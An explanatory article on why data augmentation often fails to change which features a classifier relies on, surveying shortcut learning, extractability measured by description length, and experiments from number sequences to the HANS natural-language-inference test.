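# When data augmentation fails to change what a model learns

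## What augmentation is meant to teach and how to tell whether it did

Data augmentation enlarges a machine learning training set with altered copies of its examples, or with new examples written for the purpose. An alteration to an image can be as simple as a flip or a rotation. For text, *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a survey, lists swapping in synonyms and randomly inserting, moving or deleting words. The usual aim is variety, on the theory that a model trained on more varied examples will do better on data it has not seen. Many researchers also use augmentation more narrowly, to make a model solve a task in a particular way, such as recognising a cow by its body rather than by the grass it usually stands on. Researchers disagree about how reliably augmentation does this, and about what would count as success.

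### Inductive bias

Any finite set of training examples fits many rules that give different answers on new inputs, and training ends with one of them. The computer scientist Tom Mitchell used the word bias for "any basis for choosing one generalization over another" other than consistency with the training examples. *AI Biases as Asymmetries* (2025) recounts his argument that a learner needs such a basis because consistency alone never narrows the candidates to a single rule. The usual term today is inductive bias, which *Instilling Inductive Biases with Subnetworks* (Zhang, Lepori and Pavlick, 2023) defines as "preferences for some solutions over others".

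*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) describes a toy experiment in which a network was trained to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. Every star was in the top right or bottom left of its picture, and every moon was in the top left or bottom right. At least three rules could separate the pictures: by shape, by location, or by the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller. The network, which had no built-in assumptions about images, used location, and its accuracy fell to chance once location stopped predicting the answer. A convolutional network, which applies the same small filters all over the image, could not have used location even with the same training data, so the difference comes from the network rather than the data.

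Shape is the intended feature here, the property the designers want the model to base its answer on. Location is a shortcut feature, which predicts the label in the training data but not in general.

Writers disagree about whether inductive bias includes the training data. Geirhos and colleagues include them, and *A Primer on Bayesian Neural Networks* (2023) calls augmentation itself a sort of inductive bias, since it takes knowledge of the problem to know which alterations are harmless. *Teasing Apart Architecture and Initial Weights as Sources of Inductive Bias* (Bencomo, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) uses a stricter definition that covers only factors other than the data. The stricter definition is more useful for judging augmentation because it separates covering more inputs with labelled examples from instilling a bias. Augmentation changes the data and leaves the learner as it was. If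 the designers add labelled examples of every kind of input that will ever come up, the data determine the answers and the model needs no preference. Instilling a bias must therefore mean getting the model to prefer the intended solution on inputs whose answers the training data, including the added examples, do not determine.

Data can become bias in the strict sense when training happens in stages. Fine-tuning means training an already trained model further on a smaller dataset for a particular task, and the weights it starts with are part of the learner. Bencomo and colleagues cite a network whose starting weights came from earlier practice on related tasks. It learned new linguistic rules from 100 examples, while the same architecture with ordinary starting weights needed about 20,000. *Learning Which Features Matter* (2020) fine-tuned versions of the language model RoBERTa on examples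 that fitted a grammatical rule and a superficial one equally well. Only the versions whose earlier training had used a great deal of text tended to follow the grammatical rule.

### Three kinds of augmentation

The oldest kind of data augmentation changes an input in a way that should not affect the answer and keeps the label. A photograph of a car still shows a car after a small shift or a mirror flip. Designers hope this teaches the model invariance, which means giving the same output when such changes are made. Which changes matter depends on the task. In digit recognition, for example, half a turn makes a 6 into a 9. Transforming text is riskier than transforming images, and *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* reports that simple word-level transformations, which helped small text classifiers, often make large language models worse.

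Another kind of augmentation uses counterexamples to a shortcut. The designers first find out which shortcut a model relies on and then add examples where that shortcut gives the wrong answer. Jha, Lovering and Pavlick (2020), in *Does Data Augmentation Improve Generalization in NLP?*, illustrate this with natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. Models often predicted that it did when the two sentences shared most of their words. "Man bites dog" and "dog bites man" share all of them, but neither follows from the other, so adding such pairs with the correct label increases the training loss of a model that relies on the shortcut.

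The other approach is to make a small edit that changes the correct label, then train on both versions. Researchers call the result counterfactually augmented data. In *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019) paid people to rewrite negative film reviews as positive ones and the reverse, while keeping the text coherent and making no unnecessary changes. One editor changed the "worst" scene in a sports movie to the "wildest" and raised the rating from 3 stars to 8. Everything the editor leaves alone, such as words that reveal the film's genre, now occurs under both labels and no longer predicts either. The parts that differ should be the ones that make a review positive or negative.

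People wrote the edits in that study. Developers now use language models to paraphrase existing examples and generate counterfactual ones, as *Data Optimization for LLMs* (2026) describes.

### Four rules that fit the same data

Suppose a classifier must output 1 when a photograph shows a cow and 0 when it does not, and only two features of a photograph matter: whether it contains a cow (the intended feature) and whether it contains grass (the shortcut feature). The training set consists of photographs of cows on grass, labelled 1, and photographs with neither, labelled 0. It therefore covers two of the four possible combinations. A rule can output either 0 or 1 for each of the other two, so 2 × 2 = 4 rules fit the training data perfectly.

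| Rule: answer 1 if there is... | Cow and grass | Neither | Grass only | Cow only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a cow (intended) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| grass (shortcut) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| a cow AND grass | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| a cow OR grass | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Correct answer | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Adding shortcut-only examples, here empty meadows labelled 0, eliminates the shortcut rule and the OR rule. It doesn't eliminate the AND rule, which already outputs 0 for an empty meadow. A model that follows the AND rule still depends on the grass and outputs 0 for a cow on a beach. Eliminating that rule requires intended-only examples, here cows away from grass, labelled 1. These are consistent with the OR rule, so data alone can single out the intended rule only if both kinds of example are included.

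The table also shows what each kind of augmentation can contribute. Mirroring a photograph of a cow on grass yields another cow on grass and eliminates nothing, whereas replacing the meadow with sand yields an intended-only example. Removing the cow but keeping the meadow yields a shortcut-only example, and adding a cow to a street scene yields an intended-only one. Label-changing edits in both directions could therefore in principle fill both gaps, provided the editors change only the intended feature.

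The missing examples that matter most are often the hardest to make. Jha and colleagues point out that in language tasks, shortcut-only examples tend to be easy to make and intended-only examples difficult or impossible. A simple template can produce any number of sentence pairs that share their words without one following from the other. Pairs where one sentence follows from the other but they share no words probably need a human writer. Jha and colleagues judged that most applied work up to 2020 had added shortcut-only examples, which leave the AND rule in place. Real data also contain more than one shortcut. With two shortcut features and one intended feature, there are eight kinds of input, and training data that cover two of them are consistent with 2⁶ = 64 rules.

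Trained models do end up near the AND rule. *Distinguishing rule- and exemplar-based generalization in learning systems* (Dasgupta, Grant and Griffiths, 2021) applies the same four-way division to film reviews, with sentiment as the intended feature and the presence or absence of the word "film" as the shortcut. In the initial training reviews, one sentiment always came with the word and the other never did. A small recurrent network trained on these reviews got 19.7% right on the intended-only case, the second sentiment with the word. Adding the shortcut-only case (the first sentiment without the word) to training raised that to only 30.1%, when guessing would have given 50%. A network whose training reviews never contained "film" scored 84% on the same test.

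Dasgupta and colleagues explain the result by separating a preference for some features over others, such as shape over colour, from a preference for using as many of the predictive features as possible instead of the fewest that suffice. The second preference makes a network favour the AND rule. They found the same pattern in photographs of faces, though its size varied a good deal with the pair of features. In one case, leaving blond women out of the training set raised a network's accuracy on blond men from 60.2% to 75.1%. The networks were small by present standards, so these figures should not be applied to current models, but the logic of the table holds for any learner because it concerns the data.

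### Three tests of success

The weakest test is accuracy on new inputs of the same kind as the added ones. After training with empty meadows, the classifier should answer 0 on empty meadows it has not seen. A classifier that follows the AND rule passes this test. Jha and colleagues warn that evaluating only on the targeted phenomenon is likely to overstate the gains, and that average accuracy on a standard test set can hide a gain on one kind of input and a loss on another. Geirhos and colleagues stress that standard test sets usually come from the same source as the training data, so a shortcut that works in training also works in the test.

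A better test is accuracy on out-of-distribution inputs, which come from a different source or process than the training data. For the cow classifier, that means cows on beaches, if the training set has none. Geirhos and colleagues ask that such a test have a clearly defined intended solution, which rules out testing an image classifier on white noise, for example. A fair comparison also needs a control model trained with the same number of ordinary extra examples, since more data of any sort may help.

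In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested how a model extends a small amount of new data. They trained a transformer, the type of network behind current language models, on simulated planetary orbits until it accurately predicted the planets' positions, even in solar systems it had not seen. They then fine-tuned it on a small dataset of gravitational forces. A model with a bias toward Newtonian mechanics should have filled in the remaining forces according to Newton's law. This one predicted them poorly, and the law that best described its predictions bore no resemblance to Newton's and varied with the data. The experiment did not involve augmentation, but it shows that a model can generalise well on its training task and still lack the bias its designers would infer from that success.

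The most demanding test is to find evidence of which feature the model uses internally. This evidence matters most when intended-only inputs are hard to find, because the AND rule and the intended rule agree on all other inputs. A common tool is probing, in which a separate classifier is trained to predict a property, such as the presence of grass, from the model's internal activations (the numbers it computes on the way to an answer). A successful probe shows that the activations contain the information, but *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) explains that this does not show the model relies on it, because the probe has no part in producing the model's answers. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) repeats the caution and adds that activations can contain leftovers from earlier processing that no later step uses.

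The features a probe relies on can differ widely from those that affect a model's answer. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, studied a probe for the truth of factual statements in Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, a language model from Google. They split the model's activations into thousands of features and ranked these twice, by their weight in the probe and by how sensitive the model's true-or-false answer was to them. Only 12 features appeared in the top 100 of both rankings. Removing features that ranked high on both lists flipped the answer on 13% to 27% of statements, depending on how many they removed. Removing features that ranked high only for the probe flipped 6%, and removing randomly chosen features flipped 1%. The reverse mismatch also occurs. In image models that count objects, *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) identified activations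 that changed the answer when altered, although a probe could recover little about the count from them.

Passing this test therefore requires an intervention in which the experimenter removes or alters the model's internal representation of grass and checks whether its answers about cows change. Vafa and colleagues are wary of relying on internal evidence, on the grounds that large models are hard to understand from the inside and that a mechanism found there may not predict behaviour on new data. That seems a good reason to use internal evidence alongside out-of-distribution accuracy rather than as a substitute for it.

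### Where the doubt was stated

In a 2023 paper, Zhang and colleagues proposed transplanting part of a trained network as an alternative to data augmentation. They wrote that other researchers had questioned how reliably augmentation instills inductive biases, citing three papers from 2020. They also acknowledged that augmentation had succeeded in both vision and language.

The three papers differ in how well they support the doubt. Jha and colleagues tested the question directly, on artificial data. *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data* (Huang, Liu and Bowman, 2020) reported the negative result stated in its title. *More Bang for Your Buck* (Khashabi, Khot and Sabharwal, 2020) is an odd choice for the list, since it mostly found that edited questions helped.

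## A controlled experiment with two competing features

Ordinary text is poorly suited to testing whether counterexamples change what a model relies on, because its features can rarely be separated cleanly. Even when a sentence's grammar matters for the label, its length, topic or words may also predict it. Jha and colleagues therefore used sequences of numbers, where they could include or leave out each feature at will. They expected examples containing only the shortcut to make a model stop relying on it without making the model rely on the intended feature.

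### The setup

Each input was a sequence of ten numbers from a vocabulary of 50,000, and the model had to answer 1 or 0. The shortcut feature was the presence of the number 2 anywhere in the sequence. The intended feature always determined the correct answer, and Jha and colleagues tested four versions of it: the sequence contains a 1, begins with the same number twice, begins and ends with the same number, or has the same number twice in a row anywhere. Finding a 1 is about as easy as finding a 2, since each is a single fixed symbol. The other three versions require the model to compare the numbers at different positions, whatever those numbers are.

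The model was a small LSTM, a network that reads a sequence one item at a time and carries a running summary forward. Its initial training set had 200,000 sequences. Half had both features and the label 1, and half had neither and the label 0, just as the photographs in the four-rule example had either a cow on grass or neither. The test set had 10,000 sequences for each of the four combinations of features, which gave a separate accuracy for each. Apart from the 1s and 2s, the numbers in the test sequences never appeared in training, so memorising particular pairs, such as 57 followed by 57, would not help the model on the test.

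Jha and colleagues then added both shortcut-only sequences (a 2 without the intended feature, labelled 0) and intended-only sequences (the intended feature without a 2, labelled 1). They used the same ten amounts of each, from none to 100,000, and every combination of amounts gave 100 training sets for each of the four intended features. With three runs per training set, less a few failed jobs, they trained 1,191 models. The results show what shortcut-only examples do when intended-only examples are absent, rare or plentiful.

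### Measuring extractability in bits

The experimenters needed a way to compare how hard the features were that did not depend on the outcome of the competition between them. They used minimum description length, which Voita and Titov (2020) had adapted to neural networks' internal representations in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*.

Voita and Titov explain the measure with two people, Alice and Bob. Both have the same list of inputs, but only Alice knows the labels, which here record whether the feature is present. She wants to send them to Bob in as few bits as possible. Without a model, each yes-or-no label takes one bit. If they share a model that predicts the labels, each label takes −log₂ p bits, where p is the probability the model gave to that label. This is one bit at a probability of 0.5 and about 0.015 bits at 0.99. But Bob starts without a trained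 model, so the total has to include the bits needed to get one to him.

The version that Jha and colleagues used, called the online code, does this without sending the model's weights:

1. Alice sends a small first block of labels at full cost.
2. She and Bob each train the same network, from the same starting point, on that block.
3. Alice uses the trained network to encode the next, larger block.
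4. They retrain on everything sent so far and continue until Bob has all the labels.

If there are K possible labels, and the first block contains t₁ of them, the total cost in bits is

L = t₁ log₂ K − Σ log₂ p(label | input, labels already sent),

where the sum runs over every label after the first block. A network that picks up the feature from a few examples predicts most of the later blocks well, and the total stays small. A network that needs many examples pays close to full price for a long time. The measure therefore reflects how quickly a network learns to detect a feature as well as how accurately it ends up doing so. A short code means high extractability.

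Accuracy alone can be a misleading measure of how well a model represents a feature. Voita and Titov trained classifiers on the lowest layer of ELMo, an early pretrained language model, to predict either a word's part of speech or a tag assigned to that word at random. The classifiers reached 93.7% accuracy on the real tags and 96.3% on the random ones, which wrongly suggests that the layer represents the random tags better. The code length was shorter for the real tags (173,000 bits) than for the random ones (302,000 bits), which correctly indicates that the real tags are better represented.

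Jha and colleagues computed the measure for each intended feature with 200,000 sequences, half of which had the feature. The table divides the total into the data cost, which is what it would take to send Bob the labels if he already had the fully trained network, and the model cost, which is the remainder. The examples are shortened to five numbers.

| Intended feature | Example | Data cost (bits) | Model cost (bits) |
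|---|---|---|---|
| Contains a 1 | 2 4 11 1 4 | 12 | 280 |
| Begins with a repeat | 2 2 11 12 4 | 300 | 80,000 |
| First and last match | 2 4 11 12 2 | 330 | 120,000 |
| Repeat anywhere | 11 12 2 2 4 | 580 | 250,000 |

The largest gap by far is between the first feature and the other three. The last total is also larger than it should be, since sending 200,000 labels without a model takes only 200,000 bits. *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models* (Lovering, Jha and colleagues, 2021) reports the same anomaly and traces it to overfitting. Networks trained on the small early blocks learned accidental patterns in those examples and then made confident mistakes on the next block, so encoding its labels took more bits than guessing would have. The figures are therefore more reliable for ranking the features than for measuring literal amounts of information.

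The network could learn all four features. When Jha and colleagues trained it to detect each one without a competing feature, its error on new sequences stayed below 7.5%.

### What the added examples changed

A regression across all 1,191 models estimates how accuracy changed with the number of each kind of counterexample. It controls for training set size and label balance, since adding counterexamples changes both. The coefficients are standardised, so their signs and relative sizes matter more than their absolute values.

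| Examples added | Accuracy on shortcut-only | Accuracy on intended-only | Accuracy on both | Accuracy on neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortcut-only | +0.37 | +0.03 (not significant) | −0.44 | −0.11 |
| Intended-only | −0.14 | +0.46 | +0.28 | −0.72 |

Each kind of counterexample raised accuracy on inputs of the same kind. Shortcut-only examples did not detectably change accuracy on intended-only inputs, as Jha and colleagues had predicted.

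The losses in accuracy are at least as informative as the gains. In terms of the cow classifier, adding images of empty meadows made the model better at rejecting empty meadows but worse at recognising cows in meadows. Adding images of cows on beaches made it better at recognising those cows but worse at rejecting scenes with neither cows nor grass. A model that had begun to rely on the cows themselves should not lose accuracy in either case, so the losses suggest that the model still relies on grass and has changed how grass affects its predictions.

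Adding up to about 2,000 intended-only sequences, or 1% of the training data, raised accuracy on the two kinds of input whose correct answer is 1, while accuracy on the two whose correct answer is 0 stayed flat or fell. Jha and colleagues interpret this as a move from one shortcut rule, "no 2 means 0", towards another, "no 2 means 1". They checked this by comparing inputs that match in whether they contain a 2 but differ in the intended feature. A model that looks only for the 2 would answer 1 equally often for both. The difference in how often the model answered 1 did not grow with small additions. With larger ones, it rose towards its maximum and accuracy improved on all four kinds of input together, so by then the model must have been using the intended feature.

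They call this account informal, and it can't be complete, because a model that answered 1 whenever the 2 was missing would get half of its original training set wrong. To explain a related result, Jha and colleagues suggest that the network at this stage learns other patterns, such as particular pairs of neighbouring numbers, which work in training but fail on the new numbers in the test.

Shortcut-only examples also produced two phases, but accuracy on intended-only inputs rose much more slowly in the second phase. For the two hardest features, this accuracy never became high when averaged over the amounts of intended-only data, even though accuracy on the other three kinds of input reached 100%. The AND rule in the four-rule example gives the same answers. The model had learned to detect the intended feature but answered 1 only when the input also contained a 2.

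The effect of the added data depended heavily on how extractable the intended feature was. When that feature was the presence of a 1, the model based its answers on it even with only one shortcut-only sequence for every 10,000 that had both features. When it was a repeat anywhere in the sequence, even a one-to-one ratio was not enough. At that ratio, the model had dropped the shortcut, since the presence of a 2 had almost no effect on its answers, but the presence of a repeat affected them far less than it should have. Only the runs with very many intended-only sequences came close to the intended behaviour.

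The pooled coefficient of 0.03 does not fully show how the effect varied by feature. A second regression estimated the effects for each feature separately, and there shortcut-only examples did help on intended-only inputs when the intended feature was a repeat at the start (0.19) or matching ends (0.16). These effects were a quarter to a third the size of those on shortcut-only inputs. For a repeat anywhere, the coefficient was −0.05 and not significant. The original hypothesis therefore holds fully only for the hardest feature, and Jha and colleagues describe their support for it as partial.

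For that hardest feature, when the training set had only 0 or 10 intended-only sequences, adding any number of shortcut-only sequences did not change accuracy on intended-only inputs. Likewise, with only 0 or 10 shortcut-only sequences, adding intended-only ones did not change accuracy on shortcut-only inputs. As in the four-rule example, the AND rule still fits the training data if intended-only examples are missing, and the OR rule still fits if shortcut-only examples are missing. Ten exceptions among more than 200,000 examples were evidently too few to make the model abandon either rule. When intended-only sequences made up about 1% of the data, adding shortcut-only ones sometimes lowered accuracy.

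Jha and colleagues tested one small network on one simple task with a single shortcut, and they noted that real language tasks would never be that clean. Because they always started from 200,000 sequences, they could not tell whether the turning point near 2,000 examples depends on the absolute number or on the proportion. They did vary the network's size, the length of the sequences and the size of the vocabulary for the hardest feature, with one run per setting, and reported that the trends held. They left open whether the results carry over to large pretrained models.

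### Pretrained language models

A year later, Lovering and colleagues took up that question. Probes could recover a great deal of grammatical information from the activations of models such as BERT, a Google language model that researchers often fine-tuned for classification. Yet after fine-tuning, these models often answered as if they had none. Lovering and colleagues proposed that a model's use of a feature depends less on whether the feature is present in its representation than on how easy it is to extract compared with a competing feature.

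They expressed this as a ratio, the description length of the shortcut feature divided by that of the intended feature. A ratio above 1 means the intended feature is easier. The second quantity in their hypothesis was counterevidence, the share of training examples that are shortcut-only. The higher the ratio, the less counterevidence a model should need before it stops relying on the shortcut. They left intended-only examples out of training.

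The first test repeated the number-sequence experiment, but replaced part of the training set with shortcut-only sequences instead of adding to it. When the intended feature was the presence of a 1, the ratio was about 1.3, and the model made no errors on any kind of input once 0.1% of the training data was shortcut-only. For the other three features, the ratio was 0.002 or less. When the intended feature was matching first and last numbers, the model still failed when a large share of the training examples were shortcut-only. All the models learned to answer correctly when both features were present, but those with harder intended features did not learn to when the intended feature appeared alone, which again suggests the AND rule.

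The hardest feature in this replication was matching ends, at about 398,000 bits, whereas in the earlier experiment it was a repeat anywhere. The two networks differed in details such as the size of their layers. Extractability therefore depends on both the feature and the learner, and a value measured on one network may not carry over even to a similar one.

The main experiment tested four pretrained models (BERT, RoBERTa, T5 and GPT-2), each fine-tuned to judge whether English sentences were grammatical. The comparison model was an LSTM that started from GloVe, an older set of fixed word representations. Templates generated 20 pairs of intended and shortcut features. In one pair, the intended feature was agreement between subject and verb, and the shortcut was a singular noun just before the verb. "The piano teachers of the lawyer wound the handyman" has both features. Changing "wound"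 to "wounds" breaks the agreement but keeps the singular noun, which makes the sentence a shortcut-only example. Each training set started with 2,000 sentences, and the shortcut-only share ranged from 0% to 50%.

For each pair, Lovering and colleagues recorded the lowest share at which the model's F-score on the test set (a combined measure of two kinds of error) exceeded 0.99, then correlated that share with the ratio. A strongly negative correlation means that models needed less counterevidence when the intended feature was relatively easy. The correlation was −0.82 for BERT, −0.74 for RoBERTa, −0.67 for T5 and −0.50 for GPT-2. In a plain-language summary, Lovering and colleagues use average test score instead of the share needed. By that measure, GPT-2 fits the pattern much better, with a correlation of 0.73, while the LSTM's correlation falls to 0.14. The LSTM could learn only 11 of the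 20 intended features even without competition, so it is a weak test of the pattern by either measure.

When the intended feature was easier to extract than the shortcut, the pretrained models used it even with no shortcut-only examples in training. The fine-tuning data did not favor either feature, so this preference, an inductive bias in the strict sense, must have come from the models' earlier training. Lovering and colleagues also warn that fine-tuning may not lead a model to use a feature that is not already easy enough to extract.

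One objection is that the result is close to circular. The experiment measured how extractable an intended feature was by training a classifier to separate shortcut-only sentences from sentences with both features. The model had to learn the same distinction during fine-tuning, so a distinction that is quick to learn would naturally need fewer examples. But if this fully explained the result, the description length of the intended feature alone should predict the outcome well. Its correlation with the counterevidence needed was only 0.44 for BERT and 0.14 for RoBERTa, much weaker than the correlation with the ratio, so most of the predictive power came from the ease of the competing shortcut.

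A more serious problem is that the English test sets contained no intended-only sentences, because these were often hard to generate. Without them, a test cannot distinguish the AND rule from the intended rule. A score above 0.99 therefore shows that a model no longer outputs 1 based on the shortcut alone, but not that it would output 1 for a grammatical sentence without the shortcut. In the number experiments, where this could be tested, models often failed the test.

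Earlier research on images had produced similar findings. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (2023) describes a 2020 study in which networks, given two equally predictive image features, usually favoured the one that had been easier to decode before training. Some networks in that study relied on the less predictive of two features because its relation to the label was simpler. Researchers still have no agreed way to measure how easy a feature is to learn. *Sometimes less is more* (2026) notes that some define a simple feature by the shape of the boundary it produces between classes, and others by the size of the model needed to learn it.

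Minimum description length has an advantage here, because it puts the difficulty of a rule and its errors in the same unit. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, used this to predict how much data a network needs before it changes rules. They treat training as a search for the rule with the lowest total cost, which is the number of bits needed to describe the rule plus the number of training examples times the average bits per label under that rule. The intended rule becomes cheaper overall when

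number of examples > (extra bits to describe the intended rule) ÷ (bits it saves per example).

If the intended rule takes 10,000 more bits to describe than the shortcut but saves 0.1 bits per example, the model switches to the intended rule at 100,000 examples. Counterexamples to the shortcut make the switch happen after fewer examples, because the shortcut predicts them wrongly and so needs more bits per example on average.

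Marty and colleagues tested the prediction on images of coloured handwritten digits, which a network had to classify as below or above 5. The digit's shape was the intended feature, and its colour was an easier but usually less reliable one. The researchers estimated separately how hard each rule was to learn, and predicted the training-set size at which the network would switch from one feature to the other. The predicted and actual sizes had a correlation of 0.976 across all settings, although the networks shifted gradually where the theory predicts a sharp change. The researchers also tested a watermark that was harder to learn than the shape but predicted the label better. With enough data, the networks came to rely less on the shape and more on the watermark. More data of the same kind therefore helps only while the intended feature is the best predictor in the training set.

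### Reinforcement learning and larger models

Language models can be fine-tuned with reinforcement learning as well as on labelled examples. In reinforcement learning, the model produces a response, receives a score for it and adjusts to make high-scoring responses more likely. *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features* (Cruz, Pona and colleagues, 2023) tested whether the same two quantities predict what a model learns from these scores.

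They gave GPT-2 the openings of film reviews and rewarded it for continuing in a positive tone if the intended feature was present and in a negative tone if it was absent. In one task, each prompt began with a rating out of ten. The intended feature was a high rating, and the shortcut was the word "review" after the rating. In the hardest task, the intended feature was an even number of spaces in the first part of the prompt, and the shortcut was a dash at the start. Another task swapped these roles, which made the shortcut almost impossible to extract.

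Without counterevidence, rewards on shortcut-only and intended-only prompts were higher in the tasks where the intended feature was relatively easy. The model also needed less counterevidence to earn a high reward on shortcut-only prompts when the ratio was higher. It needed 1% of training prompts for a task with a ratio of 0.65, 5% for the ratings task (0.57) and 50% for counting spaces (0.19). It needed none when the intended feature was easier than the shortcut.

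Cruz and colleagues could generate intended-only prompts in this experiment, and the results on them were mixed. Adding shortcut-only examples to training improved the reward on these prompts in the ratings task but not in most of the other tasks. Cruz and colleagues suggest that the model may have learned the three kinds of training prompt as separate cases without learning the rule behind them. This supports the doubt about the English experiments, since a model can learn to ignore the shortcut when it appears alone and still mishandle prompts that contain only the intended feature.

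In the space-counting task, a new failure appeared when half the training prompts had only the shortcut. The reward fell sharply on prompts that had both features. Only a quarter of the training prompts then called for positive text, and the model seems to have learned to write negative text for every prompt. Errors of this kind had also increased in supervised models, but there were far fewer of them. Cruz and colleagues obtained similar results with a larger version of GPT-2 and with a task about toxic text. But they used only a few feature pairs and left out runs in which the model did badly on prompts with neither feature.

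More recent work has studied larger models, though without measuring extractability. In *Spurious Tool Use*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a seven-billion-parameter model, to answer factual questions with a web search and mathematical ones with a Python interpreter. They attached an irrelevant cue, such as an instruction to put the answer between special tags, to the factual questions, then added the same cue to mathematics problems and counted how often the model searched the web.

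| Share of cue-bearing training questions that were factual | Increase in web searches on mathematics problems caused by the cue |
|---|---|
| 100% | 21.7 points |
| 90% | 12.1 points |
| 80% | 11.7 points |
| 70% | 0.0 points |
| 60% | 1.4 points |
| 50% | 2.1 points |

The shortcut-only examples in this experiment were mathematics problems that carried the cue. Adding some of them halved the effect, and adding more nearly eliminated it, which fits the claim about counterevidence. Even with none, the model searched on only 23.4% of problems with the cue, so the cue never became its main rule. A model of this size can presumably tell mathematics from trivia easily, in which case the extractability account would predict a weak shortcut. Yang and colleagues ran each condition only once, and they leave open whether the apparent threshold between 70% and 80% would appear with other cues.

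The other results fit the two-factor account less well. When attached to factual questions in training, a tag that suggested a web index raised searches on one set of mathematics problems by 39.2 points. Tags that suggested computer code, attached to the same questions, raised them by at most 3.5 points, although they predicted the search tool just as reliably and should have been about as easy to detect. The associations the model had with a cue from earlier training evidently mattered. The model also didn't learn to rely on any cue attached to the mathematics problems, a task on which it made little progress during training.

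*Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models* (Shuieh, Singhal and colleagues, 2025) covered the widest range of model sizes, using Llama models with 3, 8 and 70 billion parameters. Shuieh and colleagues put an irrelevant pattern into either 10% or 90% of the training data, for instance by making correct answers include a date, and compared three fine-tuning methods. Accuracy often fell at 90%, but in several settings it barely changed or rose. Larger models may have been more robust, though the researchers call this finding inconclusive. The experiment did not measure how extractable each pattern was, so it does not show whether extractability explains why accuracy fell in some settings and not others.

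### Changing extractability directly

Lovering and colleagues described their finding as a correlation. Features that are easy to extract might also differ in some other way that leads models to use them. The direct test is to change how extractable a feature is, keep the rest of the training the same, and see whether the model's behaviour changes.

*Beyond the Rosetta Stone* (2025) made an unwanted feature harder to extract. The experiments used made-up languages and measured how well models could use in one language what they had learned in another. The unwanted feature was the identity of the language, which encouraged models to keep the facts learned in each language separate. In the original setup, models read whole words, and because the languages shared no words, any word identified the language. Switching to single characters made the language harder to identify. To separate this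 from other effects of the switch, a third version also used characters but put one language's sentence templates in capitals, which made the language easier to identify again. With the same amount of parallel text, models transferred knowledge between languages best when they read characters and all the text was in lower case.

The opposite intervention is to give the model a better representation of what the task requires. In *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, Yang and Park (2026) pretrained 278 small transformers that differed only in random starting weights and data order. The models learned geometric relations between cities, such as distances, without receiving coordinates. Yang and Park then fine-tuned them to compute angles among cities in the same part of the world and tested them on combinations of cities from different parts. Accuracy on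 that test ranged from 7% to 50%, although the models had finished pretraining with nearly the same loss and most did well on new examples of the kind used in fine-tuning.

When Yang and Park fed the true coordinates into the network's internal activations, average accuracy rose from 17% to 90%. Shuffling the coordinates among the cities left it at 17%, so the gain came from the correct geometry and not merely from giving each city a distinct marker. They also trained two poorly performing models to imitate a good model's internal representation, which raised their accuracy to 27% and 28%. Training them to imitate its outputs left them at about 7%. These experiments show that the representation a model starts with can determine how its fine-tuning generalises. They included no competing shortcut, so they don't show how much a better representation would help when an easy one is available.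 The same kind of transfer raised the accuracy of Pythia-160M, a small language model trained on ordinary text, from 25.6% to 40.3% on questions that require two steps of inference. Only representations from the model's deeper layers had this effect.

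## Teaching sentence structure to models that count shared words

Researchers planted the shortcuts in the number-sequence experiments, but models trained for natural language inference learned one on their own. They treat shared words as a sign that one sentence follows from another, and several groups have tried to correct this by adding training examples. Researchers call the first sentence the premise and the second the hypothesis. They label a pair entailment if the premise implies the hypothesis, contradiction if it rules the hypothesis out, and neutral otherwise.

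### The HANS test

McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, built a test called HANS to find out whether models rely on shared words. It has 30,000 sentence pairs generated from 30 templates, and every word of each hypothesis also occurs in its premise. Half the pairs are entailments, so guessing scores 50%. The pairs cover three shortcuts: a model might accept any hypothesis made of the premise's words (lexical overlap), any unbroken run of words from the premise (subsequence), or any complete grammatical unit within it (constituent).

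The table gives BERT's accuracy after fine-tuning on MNLI, a collection of about 393,000 training pairs written by crowdworkers. BERT scored 84% on MNLI's own test set.

| Shortcut | Premise | Hypothesis | Entailed? | BERT's accuracy on such pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | The lawyer was advised by the actor. | The actor advised the lawyer. | Yes | 95% |
| Lexical overlap | The doctors visited the lawyer. | The lawyer visited the doctors. | No | 16% |
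| Subsequence | Angry tourists helped the lawyer. | Tourists helped the lawyer. | Yes | 99% |
| Subsequence | The senator near the lawyer danced. | The lawyer danced. | No | 4% |
| Constituent | The lawyer knew that the judges shouted. | The judges shouted. | Yes | 98% |
| Constituent | The lawyers resigned, or the artist slept. | The artist slept. | No | 16% |

Three linguists averaged 97% on a sample of the test. Crowdworkers averaged 76%, but they did about equally well on both kinds of pair, so the shortcut does not explain their errors.

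BERT misclassified every pair of sentences that differed only in having the subject and object swapped. McCoy and colleagues mainly blame the training data, because BERT did well on other tests that require telling subjects from objects. In MNLI, 2,158 pairs support the lexical overlap shortcut and 261 contradict it. About half of those 261 have a negation only in the premise, as in "I don't care" paired with "I care", and a model could handle them with a separate rule about negation.

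*Does Training on Synthetic Data Make Models Less Robust?* (Zhang and Pavlick, 2025) reports full overlap in only 1.6% of MNLI's entailed pairs. In the four-rule example's terms, MNLI has plenty of intended-only examples and very few shortcut-only ones. The OR rule, which answers "entailment" if the meaning supports it or if all the words match, fits such data well. Adding shortcut-only examples should therefore help.

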